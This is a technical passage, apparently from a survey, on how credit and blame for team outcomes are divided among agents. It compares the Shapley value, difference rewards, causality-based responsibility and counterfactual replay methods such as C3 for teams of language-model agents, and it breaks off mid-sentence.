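Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953. To apply it to a failed run, one switches the agents to their default actions one after another and records how much the outcome changes at each step. An agent's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders. (One of Shapley's axioms is also called additivity, but, as *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains, it concerns adding several games together, not adding up agents' separate contributions within one game.)

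The total is correct because the steps in any order lead from the observed outcome to the outcome with every action changed, and only the division of that total depends on the order. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) describes the same property for risk factors such as smoking and high blood pressure. If these are hypothetically removed from a population one at a time, the total reduction in disease is the same in every order. The reduction credited to each factor can vary, because removing an earlier factor has already prevented some of the cases that removing a later one would have prevented.

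For the unchecked report, whichever agent changes first receives the whole loss of −1 and the other receives 0. For the two bugs, the whole loss goes to whichever programmer changes second. Averaging over the two orders gives every agent −½. In general, agent A's Shapley value is *D*_A − *I*/2, so the two agents share the interaction term equally. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) explains that, with more agents, the Shapley value splits each group's interaction term equally among its members.

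Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, tested this on a simulated failure with a known cause. The run had three steps and failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. Shah estimated the Shapley values by redrawing different sets of steps. The two steps received 0.44 and 0.45, the irrelevant step received about 0, and the total was 0.909, compared with a correct value of 0.91. That value implies that a redrawn step goes wrong 30% of the time. Redrawing either of the two steps alone would therefore prevent the failure 70% of the time, so scoring them that way would give a total of 1.4.

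The main drawback is the amount of computation, since ten agents have 1,024 combinations of observed and default actions. Ferguson and colleagues recommend averaging over at least 1,000 randomly chosen orders, and Li, Kuang and colleagues also use random sampling, with a critic to predict each outcome. Some methods use a simpler calculation, but their scores no longer add up to the correct total. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) says its credit for language-model agents approximates the Shapley value, but for each worker agent it computes only the change in reward when that agent is masked. This is a difference reward, which would give both programmers a score of 0.

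### Why an even split does not explain the mismatch

If each agent's default in the units mismatch is the other unit, each agent's Shapley value is the average of −1 and +1, which is 0. The values add up correctly, but only because the actual run is compared with another failed run, in which both agents switch units.

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) avoids fixed defaults by measuring a group's loss as how much better the team would have done if its members had responded as well as possible to everyone else's behaviour. In the units mismatch, the Extractor alone could have raised the score by 1, as could the Calculator alone or the two together. Each agent's Shapley value is therefore half the loss, shown in the table as a negative number.

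| Failure | Difference rewards | *I* | Shapley values, fixed defaults | Shapley values, best responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked report | −1 and −1 | −1 | −½ and −½ | −½ and −½ |
| Two bugs | 0 and 0 | +1 | −½ and −½ | −½ and −½ |
| Units mismatch | −1 and −1 | −2 | 0 and 0 | −½ and −½ |

The last column shows the same even split for all three failures. Any method that divides the whole loss and treats interchangeable agents equally must produce this split, so it doesn't show what went wrong. In the units example, nobody had told the agents which unit to use or required the Extractor to label its number. The method divides the loss only among the agents it counts, which include neither the developer nor the missing convention. If the developer counted as a third participant who could have prevented the failure by specifying a unit, each of the three would receive a third of the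 blame. A blame score should therefore meet other requirements besides adding up to the correct total.

Triantafyllou and colleagues apply their method to policies and average scores, not to single runs. Under the stated policies, the team in the units example scores 0.74 on average and could score 1, so the loss is 0.26. The Extractor could raise the average to 0.8 by always writing metric, and the Calculator could raise it to 0.9 by always assuming metric. The Shapley values assign 0.08 of the loss to the Extractor and 0.18 to the Calculator. The Calculator's share is larger because it departs from metric twice as often as the Extractor. Unlike COMA's advantages, these figures do not average out to zero.

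But if the Calculator always assumed imperial, the figures would be 0.5 for the Extractor and 0.4 for the Calculator. The Extractor would receive more blame because it still varied its unit, while the Calculator never did. If the Extractor then always wrote metric, the split would be even again. Both agents would be consistent but fail every time, and the scores would not show that they needed a shared convention.

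### When additivity is a fair approximation

Additivity is a reasonable assumption when agents work on separate subtasks and the team's score is the sum of the results. In *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2019) studied a game in which six firefighters protect seven houses and each firefighter can reach only two. A burning house earns the team 2 points if one firefighter attends and 3 if two do, so only firefighters who can reach the same house interact.

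Castellini and colleagues trained models with a separate term for each agent, as in VDN, and models with a term for every pair of agents. They then measured the correlation between each model's ranking of the joint actions and the true ranking, where 1 means perfect agreement. In the firefighting game, the correlation was 0.88 with one-agent terms and 1.00 with pair terms. In another game, six agents had to divide themselves as evenly as possible between two options. The correlation was 0.00 with one-agent terms, because neither option is better on its own, and again 1.00 with pair terms.

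Additivity can also be a good approximation when the changes are small. Suppose two agents work in sequence and the team succeeds only if both do their part. If each independently succeeds 90% of the time, the team succeeds 81% of the time. Making either agent perfect would raise this to 90%, so each has a difference reward of −0.09. Together these account for 0.18 of a loss of 0.19. If each agent succeeds only half the time, the scores account for 0.5 of a loss of 0.75. In a single run where both agents fail, as the two programmers did, the scores account for none of the loss. So additivity can describe a reliable team's average performance well but fail completely for the run a developer wants to explain.

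Whether effects add up also depends on the scale used to measure them. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* distinguishes interactions measured by differences in response rates from those measured by ratios. The two agents that work in sequence interact when effects are measured as differences but not as ratios, because their success rates multiply. Taking logarithms would make their contributions additive, but the contributions would no longer be shares of the failed runs, and a score of 0 has no logarithm.

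### Testing for additivity

For two agents, a developer can test directly whether the reward is additive by obtaining all four outcomes and calculating *I*. A team of ten agents has 45 pairs, so a developer might instead change each agent alone, then all of them together, and compare the sum of the individual scores with the total loss. If the two differ, the reward is not additive, but a match doesn't prove that it is. Suppose the Writer, the Checker and the two programmers form one team, and its score is the number of tasks it completes. In a run where both tasks fail, the four difference rewards add up to −2, which matches the loss because the interaction terms of −1 and +1 cancel.

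With enough recorded runs, one can also fit one-agent terms and then pair terms, as Castellini and colleagues did, and see how much the error falls. The remaining error matters too, because it may come from interactions among larger groups. In another of their games, six agents earned a reward only if exactly one of them sent a telegram. Models with one-agent terms, pair terms or terms for every trio all ranked the joint actions fairly well, with a correlation of 0.82, but they all ranked highest the joint action in which nobody sends a telegram, which earns nothing.

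Language-model agents add noise because the same change can lead to different outcomes on different runs. If each of the four combinations succeeds about half the time and the developer runs each one 100 times, the standard error of *I* is about 0.1. An interaction term of 0.2 would then be barely distinguishable from zero, even though it would change an agent's share of the blame by 0.1.

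## What a blame score must satisfy that a training signal need not

A fair division of blame has to meet other conditions besides adding up to the loss. Triantafyllou and colleagues list such conditions, prove that some conflict, and test how well several methods meet them.

### Blame as a share of the shortfall

Let *J*(π) be the team's expected return when its agents follow the policies π, and let π* be the best possible set of policies. The team's shortfall is

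Δ = *J*(π*) − *J*(π).

For any group *S* of agents, Δ(*S*) is how much the return would rise if the members of *S* switched to the best policies available to them while all other agents kept their current policies. A blame method gives each agent *i* a score βᵢ ≥ 0. Blame is therefore positive, unlike the difference reward or advantage of a harmful action, which is negative.

The simplest method is marginal contribution. It sets βᵢ = Δ(*i*), the amount the team would gain if agent *i* alone switched to its best response. In the units example, where each agent's best response is always to use metric, this gives the Extractor 0.06 and the Calculator 0.16. These add up to 0.22, which is less than the shortfall of 0.26.

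The table lists the main conditions. In the last two rows, π′ᵢ is a different policy for agent *i*, β′ᵢ is its blame under that policy, and β̂ᵢ is the blame it receives when the developer has to estimate how the agents behave.

| Condition | Meaning | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The total blame is no more than the shortfall | Σ βᵢ ≤ Δ |
| Efficiency | The total blame equals the shortfall | Σ βᵢ = Δ |
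| Symmetry | Two agents that would add the same amount to every group get equal blame | βᵢ = βⱼ if Δ(*S* + *i*) = Δ(*S* + *j*) for every *S* without *i* and *j* |
| Invariance | An agent that would add nothing to any group gets no blame | βᵢ = 0 if Δ(*S* + *i*) = Δ(*S*) for every *S* |
| Performance monotonicity | An agent does not get more blame for a policy that serves the team at least as well | β′ᵢ ≤ βᵢ if *J*(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ *J*(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) |
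| Blackstone consistency | An agent does not get more blame because its developer is uncertain | β̂ᵢ ≤ βᵢ |

A training signal can violate most of these properties without harm. Adding a constant to all of one agent's scores doesn't change what the agent learns, but it breaks efficiency, symmetry and invariance. COMA's advantages average to zero for every agent, so their averages cannot add up to any shortfall. Performance monotonicity is closer to what training needs, because it resembles Wolpert and Tumer's requirement that whatever helps the agent must also help the team. A blame score needs it too if blame leads to penalties, because an agent should not be able to reduce its penalty by performing worse.

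Blackstone consistency is named after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer.

### Why four of the conditions conflict

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity together. Their proof uses a one-step game in which two agents each choose action 0, 1 or 2. The table gives the team's score.

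| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 | Agent 2 chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses 0** | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| **Agent 1 chooses 1** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Agent 1 chooses 2** | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

Suppose both agents choose 0, so the team scores 0. Either agent could raise the score to 2, the highest possible, by switching to action 2. Symmetry and efficiency therefore require each agent's blame to be 1.

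Now suppose Agent 1 chooses 1 instead, which raises the score to 0.9. Agent 2 can no longer affect the score, so invariance requires its blame to be 0. Agent 1 could still add 1.1 by choosing 2, and efficiency requires its blame to equal that full amount. Its blame has risen from 1 to 1.1 although it did better, which violates performance monotonicity.

Agent 1's partial improvement left its teammate unable to help, so Agent 1 took all the blame. The same could happen to a Writer that sends a mediocre report straight to the user. The user may get a better report than if the Writer had passed a terrible draft to an Editor that failed to fix it, but the Writer is the only agent to blame.

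As a compromise, Triantafyllou and colleagues propose average participation. They call an agent pivotal if it would add something to at least one group. Agents that aren't pivotal get no blame, and the blame of a pivotal agent is

βᵢ = (1/(2ⁿ − 1)) Σ Δ(*S*)/*p*(*S*),

where the sum runs over all the groups that contain agent *i*, and *p*(*S*) is the number of pivotal agents in the group. In other words, the method splits each group's possible improvement equally among its pivotal members and then averages over all the groups. In the units example, this gives the Extractor about 0.063 and the Calculator about 0.097.

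These add up to only 0.16 of the 0.26 shortfall. Average participation satisfies validity, symmetry and invariance but not efficiency, since the total blame is the average of Δ(*S*) over all groups. It guarantees performance monotonicity only when the agent's new policy leaves the same agents pivotal. In the game above, Agent 1's blame falls from 1 to 0.73 when the agent switches from 0 to 1, as it should. But if every 0.9 in the table were 0.1, its blame would rise from 1 to 1.27, although the switch would still help the team.

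### Two experiments

The first experiment tested performance monotonicity in a grid of 64 cells. A driver steers a vehicle towards a goal worth 1 point, past hazards that deduct 0.5 points each. A supervisor can replace the driver's move with the correct one, but each override deducts 0.05 points. Triantafyllou and colleagues gave the supervisor various beliefs about how often the driver makes good moves, and trained it to act as well as possible under each belief. The supervisor helps the team most when its belief is correct, so it should get the least blame then.

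Marginal contribution and average participation passed this test. The Shapley value failed, as did the Banzhaf index, which averages an agent's effect over all groups of its teammates with equal weight. For two agents, the two methods are identical, and the supervisor's blame is

½ [*J*(driver, best supervisor) − *J*(driver, supervisor)] + ½ [*J*(best team) − *J*(best driver, supervisor)].

The second half measures how well the supervisor would have done with a perfect driver, who never needs correcting. Every override would then waste 0.05. A supervisor can therefore reduce its blame by overriding the real driver less often than it should. Likewise, the Shapley value would penalize a Checker for rechecking every figure from a careless Writer, because that rechecking would have wasted time with a careful one.

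In the second experiment, four agents moved through a graph and chose at each step between an upper and a lower level. The agents had weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the team earned +1 if the total weight on the lower level reached a threshold, and −1 otherwise. All four always went to the upper level, so the team failed at every step. The thresholds were 1, 7, 9 and 10, which at least one, two, three or four agents respectively had to change level to reach. These numbers determine how much blame each method assigns in total, as a share of the shortfall:

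| Agents that must change | Marginal contribution | Banzhaf index | Average participation | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 125% | 33% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 75% | 13% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 50% | 7% | 100% |

Marginal contribution assigns the whole shortfall to each agent that could have fixed the problem alone, and assigns no blame when two agents had to change together to fix it. The difference reward has the same weakness, and it counted the loss from the unchecked report twice and missed the loss from the two bugs.

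Shapley values always add up to the right total, but the way they divide blame may seem unfair. With a threshold of 7, the agent with weight 4 gets 7/12 of the blame and the agent with weight 1 gets only 1/12, although all four agents behaved identically. The shares depend on each agent's power to prevent the failure rather than on its conduct.

### When the developer has to estimate the agents' policies

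A developer usually has to estimate the agents' policies from a limited number of runs. Triantafyllou and colleagues compared three ways to compute the Shapley value from these estimates. Treating the best estimate as exact typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. Assuming the plausible policies with the highest return kept the total blame within the shortfall, but an individual agent could still get too much. The third method, designed to satisfy Blackstone consistency, made a separate calculation for each agent using assumptions favourable to that agent. It never gave an agent too much blame, but it assigned less total blame as the uncertainty grew. With four agents, it also took about 92 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for the first method.

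For example, suppose a developer knows the Extractor's habits but has only about 60 runs to estimate the Calculator's from. The Calculator might assume metric between 70% and 90% of the time. Under marginal contribution, its blame would then be between 0.08 and 0.24, and the Extractor's between 0.04 and 0.08. The lowest values for each agent add up to 0.12, less than half the true shortfall. They also can't both be right, because the Calculator's is correct only if it assumes metric 90% of the time, and the Extractor's only if the Calculator does so 70% of the time.

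In the experiments, the Blackstone-consistent version of marginal contribution assigned no blame even when the possible errors were fairly small. Average participation stayed closest to the blame it would have assigned with full information, while the Shapley value assigned more blame in total. Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that assigning too little blame is also harmful because it weakens the incentive to behave well.

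### Default action, habit or best action

Every score in this family compares what an agent did with an alternative it might have chosen. A difference reward uses a default action, COMA uses what the agent usually does, and marginal contribution uses the best available policy. The next table applies each comparison to the failed run, in which the Extractor wrote metric units and the Calculator assumed imperial. Each number is how much worse the agent's action was than the alternative.

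| Standard | Extractor | Calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Default action: use the other unit | 1 | 1 |
| Default action: use metric | 0 | 1 |
| The agent's own habit | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Best action, given what the other agent did | 1 | 1 |
| Best action, given what the other agent usually does | 0 | 0.8 |

Comparing an agent's action with a default action suits an agent with clear instructions, because someone must already have decided what the agent should do. If the comparison is with the agent's usual behaviour instead, that behaviour has to be good enough, so this choice suits a competent agent that performed unusually badly.

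The best available action is the most demanding standard, and the last two rows show that it depends on what the agent could have known. In hindsight, the Extractor should have written imperial, but metric was its best choice before the run.

This standard does have the advantage of excluding failures that nobody could have prevented. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that will certainly be late if it turns left at a junction and has a 20% chance of being late if it turns right. If it turns left, its responsibility for being late is at most 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, because turning right could also have made it late.

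*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) shows how much credit depends on the standard of comparison, even when a single agent succeeds. The agent took 13 steps to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. When it was compared with an agent that moves at random, nearly every step earned similar credit, because each one was necessary. When it was compared with an agent that heads straight for the goal but ignores walls, the steps after the door earned almost nothing, because that agent would have taken them too. The credit went instead to collecting the key, opening the door and some of the early moves.

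### Which actions caused a particular failure

Marginal contribution and average participation, as defined above, score an agent's policy by its average results, but developers often want to explain a single run. The usual starting point in law is the but-for test, which counts an action as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. If no single action passes, one looks for the smallest set of actions that does. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl extended this test by letting one hold some of the other actions fixed as they actually happened.

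*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) shows how this extension can fail when agents respond to one another. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. If the poison stays in the wine, moving the antidote to the wine would have saved the victim, so the extended test counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause. But the assassin would have responded by poisoning the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome. A difference reward has the same problem if it holds fixed a later agent's message that was a reply to the message being changed.

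Their own definition starts with a smallest set of changes that would have prevented the outcome. An action in that set is part of the cause if the agent would still have had the same information when it acted. Otherwise, it is only a background condition. The bodyguard's choice no longer counts as a cause, because the set that includes it must also include a change to the assassin's action, and that change alone is enough to prevent the outcome.

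Hana Chockler and Halpern had earlier defined a degree of responsibility based on causes. If preventing the outcome requires changing *k* actions, and *m* of these are both part of the cause and the agent's own, the agent's degree is *m*/*k*, or the highest such value if there are several causes. Each agent gets 1 for the unchecked report and 1 for the units mismatch, and each programmer gets ½ for the two bugs. The degrees need not add up to 1, so they can distinguish failures for which the Shapley value divides blame in the same way.

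But an agent can lower this degree by being more determined to do harm. Suppose an assassin poisons the water and would have made another attempt if he had not made this one. Saving the victim now requires two changes instead of one, so the assassin's responsibility falls from 1 to ½. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic prevent this by leaving the agent's own background actions out of *k*. They also average over all the causes instead of using only the highest value.

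They tested the definitions on a card game between two teams of two. In most games where the team they studied took 12 actions in total, the but-for test misclassified at least three of those actions as causes, judged by the requirement that the agent's information stay the same. The largest total change in the agents' responsibility from correcting such errors in any one game ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method. In one drawn game, they found 19 combinations of causes and background conditions, and which agent was more responsible depended on how they counted these combinations.

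The method requires the agents' policies and the random events of the run, and the original version searched through all possible alternative actions. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) reduces the computation with a more selective tree search. Missing information about random events is harder to deal with. A developer who knows only how often an agent makes each choice still doesn't know what it would have chosen in this run if it had received a different message.

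### Effects that pass through other agents

An action can also affect the outcome mainly by changing what a teammate does. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) studies a simulation in which an AI recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician can override them. Suppose the patient would have recovered if the AI had recommended treatment E instead of C. E may be the better treatment, or it may be so poor that the clinician would have overridden it with another treatment.

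To separate these possibilities, they consider three versions of the run:

- the AI recommends E, and the clinician responds to whatever follows
- the AI recommends C, as it actually did
- the AI takes its actual actions, but the clinician takes the later actions it would have taken in the version with E

The difference in outcome between the last two is the part of the effect that passes through the clinician. The researchers took simulated treatments that had failed and looked for changes by the AI that would have succeeded at least 80% of the time. Even when the clinician had fairly high trust in the AI, close to 40% of these changes had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician. A score based on the total effect would count all of them as serious mistakes by the AI.

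The estimates depend on an assumption about how random events influence each choice, and can be far off if that assumption is wrong. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) extends the idea by separating the effect that passes through agents from the effect that passes through the environment, then dividing the first effect among the individual agents.

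### Different rules for success and failure

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose different rules for success and failure in a team of language-model agents. After a success, they divide the team's score by the Shapley value, replacing absent agents with a baseline such as no response. A failed run scores 0, which leaves nothing to divide, so they look for the first error, penalize harmful steps and reward later attempts to repair the damage. An existing method for single models treats every step after the first error as invalid, which would be unfair to an agent that tried to correct a teammate's mistake.

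The proposal is purely theoretical, and part of it does not work as described. After a success, a judge labels each of an agent's messages +1, 0 or −1, and the agent's credit is divided among them accordingly. The messages' rewards do not always add up to the agent's credit, although Yang and colleagues state that they do. For example, if an agent has a credit of 0.6 and three messages labelled +1, +1 and −1, the rewards are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.2, which add up to only 0.2.

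Finding the first error also requires a standard of correct behaviour. In the units example, the Extractor made the first error if it should have labelled its number. Otherwise, the Calculator made it by assuming a unit without checking. With two bugs, the rule picks the earlier one, although fixing it alone would not have helped.

### Knowledge, duty and control

When people judge blame, they consider more than an agent's effect on the outcome. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) asks annotators to rate blame from "no" to "high" and to consider whether the agent acted intentionally, knowingly and voluntarily, and whether it violated a reasonable expectation or obligation. The annotators judge responsibility separately, because someone can be responsible for an outcome but deserve little blame for it. Chockler and Halpern make a similar distinction, in which only blame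 depends on what the agent believed.

The scores account only indirectly for what an agent knew. An agent's best response depends on how its teammates behave, but the calculation doesn't check whether the agent could have found out how they behave. The scores also account only partly for what an agent could control. Invariance protects an agent that could not have made a difference under any policy, but not a language-model agent that could have made a difference only under policies its model, prompt or tools rule out.

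A blame score can even be higher for an agent who did its duty than for one who did not. Triantafyllou and colleagues give the example of two drivers who collide at a junction while driving below the speed limit. One ran a stop sign but could not have done anything else to avoid the accident. The other broke no rule but would probably have avoided it by speeding. A method that considers only outcomes puts more blame on the second driver, who obeyed the law.

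In the units example, suppose the Extractor's prompt had included an instruction to write the unit beside every number, and the Extractor ignored it. Most people would blame the Extractor. But if its policy and the possible outcomes were the same as before, its COMA advantage, marginal contribution and Shapley value would be the same too. A difference reward could reflect the broken instruction only if the developer chose the labelled number as the default action.

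## Credit for messages in teams of language-model agents

A language-model agent's action is a whole message, so a critic like COMA's has no short list of actions to score. A developer can instead sample alternatives by having the agent write several more messages from the same prompt. If the agents communicate only in text, the developer can also return to an earlier moment by giving them the same text again, which is an advantage over working with StarCraft units.

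Few researchers have used counterfactual credit assignment to score individual messages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* sorts 84 works up to May 2026 by what receives the credit, which is a whole agent in 23 of them and a message in two. Only one, C3, explicitly estimates how a different message would have changed the outcome. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) counts 56 credit assignment methods for language models up to the end of July 2026, including four for teams.

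### When a restart is exact

Chen and colleagues developed C3 (credit assignment by counterfactual continuation) to train teams of language-model agents. The method goes back to a chosen point in the trace, replaces one message, and has the rest of the team continue to the end. The average reward over several such continuations estimates how good the replacement message is.

The estimate is correct on average only if the recorded text contains everything that matters for the rest of the run. Chen and colleagues call this condition "the trace is the state". Let *S*ᵤ be the complete state of the system just before message *u*, and let τ₍ᵤ₎ be the part of the trace recorded by then. The condition is that, for every message *a* one might want to test,

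P(later messages, reward | insert *a* after restoring τ₍ᵤ₎) = P(later messages, reward | insert *a* after restoring *S*ᵤ).

After a message is replaced, the later messages may differ completely from those in the original run. Only the text before the replaced message stays fixed, because the later agents' reactions are part of the effect of replacing it. This avoids a problem with COMA and difference rewards, which can hold fixed a reply to a message that no longer exists.

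Chen and colleagues sort systems into three cases:

- **Recorded.** The trace contains every relevant tool result, memory and decision about which agent acts next, and the restart restores them all. The condition holds.
- **Resampled.** Some component is random, and the restart draws it again with the correct probabilities. The estimate is still right on average but noisier.
- **Hidden state.** Something that affects the outcome is neither in the trace nor redrawn correctly, such as a database that an agent has changed. The method then guarantees nothing.

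They put a system in the hidden-state case unless its developer can show that it belongs in one of the other cases. Their own test teams meet the condition because a fixed template builds each prompt from the task and the earlier messages. The units example also meets it if the Calculator picks a unit at random each time. If the Calculator looks up the last document's unit in a file that the trace omits, a restart could give the wrong answer.

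Zhang proves that hidden state can leave even the sign of a message's credit undetermined. Suppose an agent writes message A when a hidden setting is on and message B when it is off, the setting is on half the time, and every run succeeds. In one possible case, A would always work but B would fail with the setting on, so A is better by ½ on average. In another, B would always work but A would fail with the setting off, so A is worse by ½ on average. The traces are identical in both cases, so no analysis of them can determine which message is better.

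Zhang also separates three operations that people loosely call replay: feeding the text back into the model, resuming the model's exact internal state, and restoring the outside environment. The first can give slightly different results from the second, and neither restores a website or a file. Zhang therefore recommends repeating supposedly identical restarts to see how much their results vary.

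### How C3 scores a message

At the chosen point, the agent writes *n* alternative messages from the same prompt. The rest of the team continues from message *j* a total of *c*ⱼ times, and *Q̂*ⱼ is the average reward. The baseline is the average for the other alternatives, weighted by their numbers of continuations:

*b*₋ⱼ = Σₖ≠ⱼ *c*ₖ *Q̂*ₖ / Σₖ≠ⱼ *c*ₖ, and *Â*ⱼ = *Q̂*ⱼ − *b*₋ⱼ.

Leaving message *j* out of its own baseline prevents a good message from raising the standard it has to meet. If the trace is the state and the numbers of continuations do not depend on the results, then *Â*ⱼ is an unbiased estimate of

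*A*(*u*) = E[*R* | the prompt and the message] − E[*R* | the prompt],

where *R* is the reward at the end of the run. This is how much the message changed the team's expected reward, given everything that had already happened.

Suppose a developer wants to score the Extractor's choice of metric. The Extractor writes four alternatives, of which three happen to be metric and one imperial, and the Calculator continues from each of them four times. The results might be:

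| Extractor's message | Successes out of 4 | Average of the other three | C3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric, first draw | 4 | 0.58 | +0.42 |
| Metric, second draw | 3 | 0.67 | +0.08 |
| Metric, third draw | 3 | 0.67 | +0.08 |
| Imperial | 1 | 0.83 | −0.58 |

The signs are right, but the three metric messages are equally good, so the gap between +0.42 and +0.08 is due only to chance. The scores also depend on which alternatives are in the group. With exact success rates of 0.8 for metric and 0.2 for imperial, each metric message in this group would score +0.20, but the average score for metric over all the groups the Extractor might have produced is only 0.80 − 0.74 = +0.06.

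Chen and colleagues derive how much noise the continuations add. Let σ² be the variance of the reward once the message is fixed, and let *B*ᵤ = *nc* be the total number of continuations at this point, divided equally among the alternatives. For a given set of alternatives,

Var(*Â*ⱼ) = σ²*n*² / (*B*ᵤ(*n* − 1)).

In the example, σ² is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the variance is about 0.053 and the standard deviation is 0.23, nearly four times the score of +0.06 that the developer wants to measure. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.02 would take about 530 continuations of each alternative. This noise averages out in training, but a developer explaining one failure has only one problem to work with.

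The formula contains no term for the number of agents. Chen and colleagues checked it on six teams whose runs had 2 to 10 messages, and the noise they observed was between 0.90 and 1.07 times the prediction. A longer run still takes more continuations to score, because they are divided among its messages. If a developer can generate only eight, a run of five messages has an average of 1.6 per message, but a comparison needs at least two.

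### Checking the scores against longer measurements

Because restarts are repeatable, Chen and colleagues could test credit scores directly. They used a two-agent team in which a Reasoner writes a plan for a mathematics problem and an Actor writes the solution. Both agents ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. At each of 100 test points, the Reasoner wrote four plans, and the researchers used 16 fresh continuations of each plan to produce a reference ranking. C3 then ranked the same plans using four separate continuations of each.

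C3's rank correlation with the reference was 0.69, where 1 means the same order every time, and a learned critic's was 0.29. Two independent references of 16 continuations each had a rank correlation of 0.73, so C3's four continuations matched the reference almost as well as a second set of 16 did.

The critic was a small text encoder that read the prompt and the plan and predicted the average reward. It had learned from 400 other points, with 16 continuations at each. Training it on two and four times as much data did not close the gap. Still, the two methods had different information, since C3 ran the plans it was ranking, while the critic judged them from their text and used no continuations at the test points. A larger critic might have done better. The result fits what Moghaddasi found when testing critics in the wildfire simulator.

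The imperfect agreement between two references also shows that ordinary messages are hard to rank. Even with 16 continuations of each plan, a developer who repeated the whole measurement would often get a somewhat different order.

Scores for the opening message were much less reliable in longer teams. Chen and colleagues measured reliability by taking four continuations of each of four alternatives, splitting the continuations into two halves, and calculating how well the two halves agreed in ranking the alternatives. The table also shows how much the alternatives really differed in value and how much noise remained after averaging four continuations.

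| Team | Messages | Agreement between halves | Variance of true values | Variance from noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 2 | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| Two agents, two turns each | 4 | 0.46 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 4 | 0.28 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
| Three agents in a chain | 3 | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Five agents in a chain | 5 | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| Ten agents in a chain | 10 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

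The noise roughly doubled from the shortest chain to the longest, but the real differences between alternatives shrank by a factor of about 25. In the ten-agent chain, the opening agent only restates the problem before nine more agents plan, solve, criticize and check, and one restatement is about as good as another. By the same figures, two independent measurements would need roughly 65 continuations of each restatement to correlate at 0.5.

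Length is not the only cause of unreliable scores, because the setup with two agents and two turns each had more messages than the three-agent chain but much more reliable scores. The opening agent's job and the later agents' ability to correct it probably matter too. Chen and colleagues tested only the opening message, so messages near the end of a long chain may be easier to score.

These figures describe messages from an agent doing its usual job. If the first agent miscopied a number, the effect on the outcome could be large, and a few continuations might reveal it. An early error that later agents usually repair would be hard to detect this way, even if it contributed to the failure being investigated.

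### Training with C3

Chen and colleagues trained the two-agent team with three methods, each starting from the same model and using eight final rewards per problem. MAPPO used a critic. MAGRPO gave every message in a run the same score, based on how that run compared with others on the same problem. In C3, the Reasoner wrote two plans and the Actor answered each one four times. These eight answers were used to assign credit to both agents, as continuations of the Reasoner's plans and as alternatives for the Actor.

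| Accuracy on MATH500 | Messages up to 512 tokens | Messages up to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 88.5% |
| MAPPO | 69.3% | 88.9% |
| MAGRPO | 74.5% | 89.0% |
| C3 | 82.8% | 89.5% |

MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems whose answers a program can check. With the short limit, C3 led MAGRPO by 8.3 points on average over five training runs of each method. With the longer limit, C3 led by half a point, based on one training run of each. MAGRPO's score with the longer limit was measured before its training broke down and its accuracy fell to 1.9%. All the models scored lower with the short limit, so part of C3's larger lead there may come from learning to finish in time. On two easier sets of problems, C3 and MAGRPO scored almost the same with both limits.

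With the longer limit, C3 also used fewer training tokens (120 million) than MAPPO (192 million) or MAGRPO (214 million). Generating two plans with four answers each takes ten messages, six fewer than eight separate runs of a two-agent team. In a three-agent team, C3 used 32% fewer tokens than MAPPO.

### Removing a message instead of replacing it

CCPO, the method in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, uses a simpler comparison. It scores the Thinker by comparing the team's reward with the reward the Solver gets when it answers without the Thinker's analysis. The Solver cannot be scored this way, because removing it would leave no answer. CCPO instead gives the Solver a mixture of the two rewards, with more weight on the team's reward if the Thinker has usually been helpful.

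With one training algorithm, four small models scored 1.0 to 2.2 points higher on MATH500 when trained with CCPO's credit than with a shared reward. Results on other mathematics tests were mixed, and in one case accuracy fell from 57.5% to 45%. Each figure comes from a single training run. CCPO also checks more answers per problem than shared-reward training does, so the comparison does not control for computation.

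Removal answers a different question from replacement. Write *Q*(*a*) for the expected reward after message *a*, *Q*(∅) for the expected reward with no message, and *V* for the average over the messages the agent might write. Then

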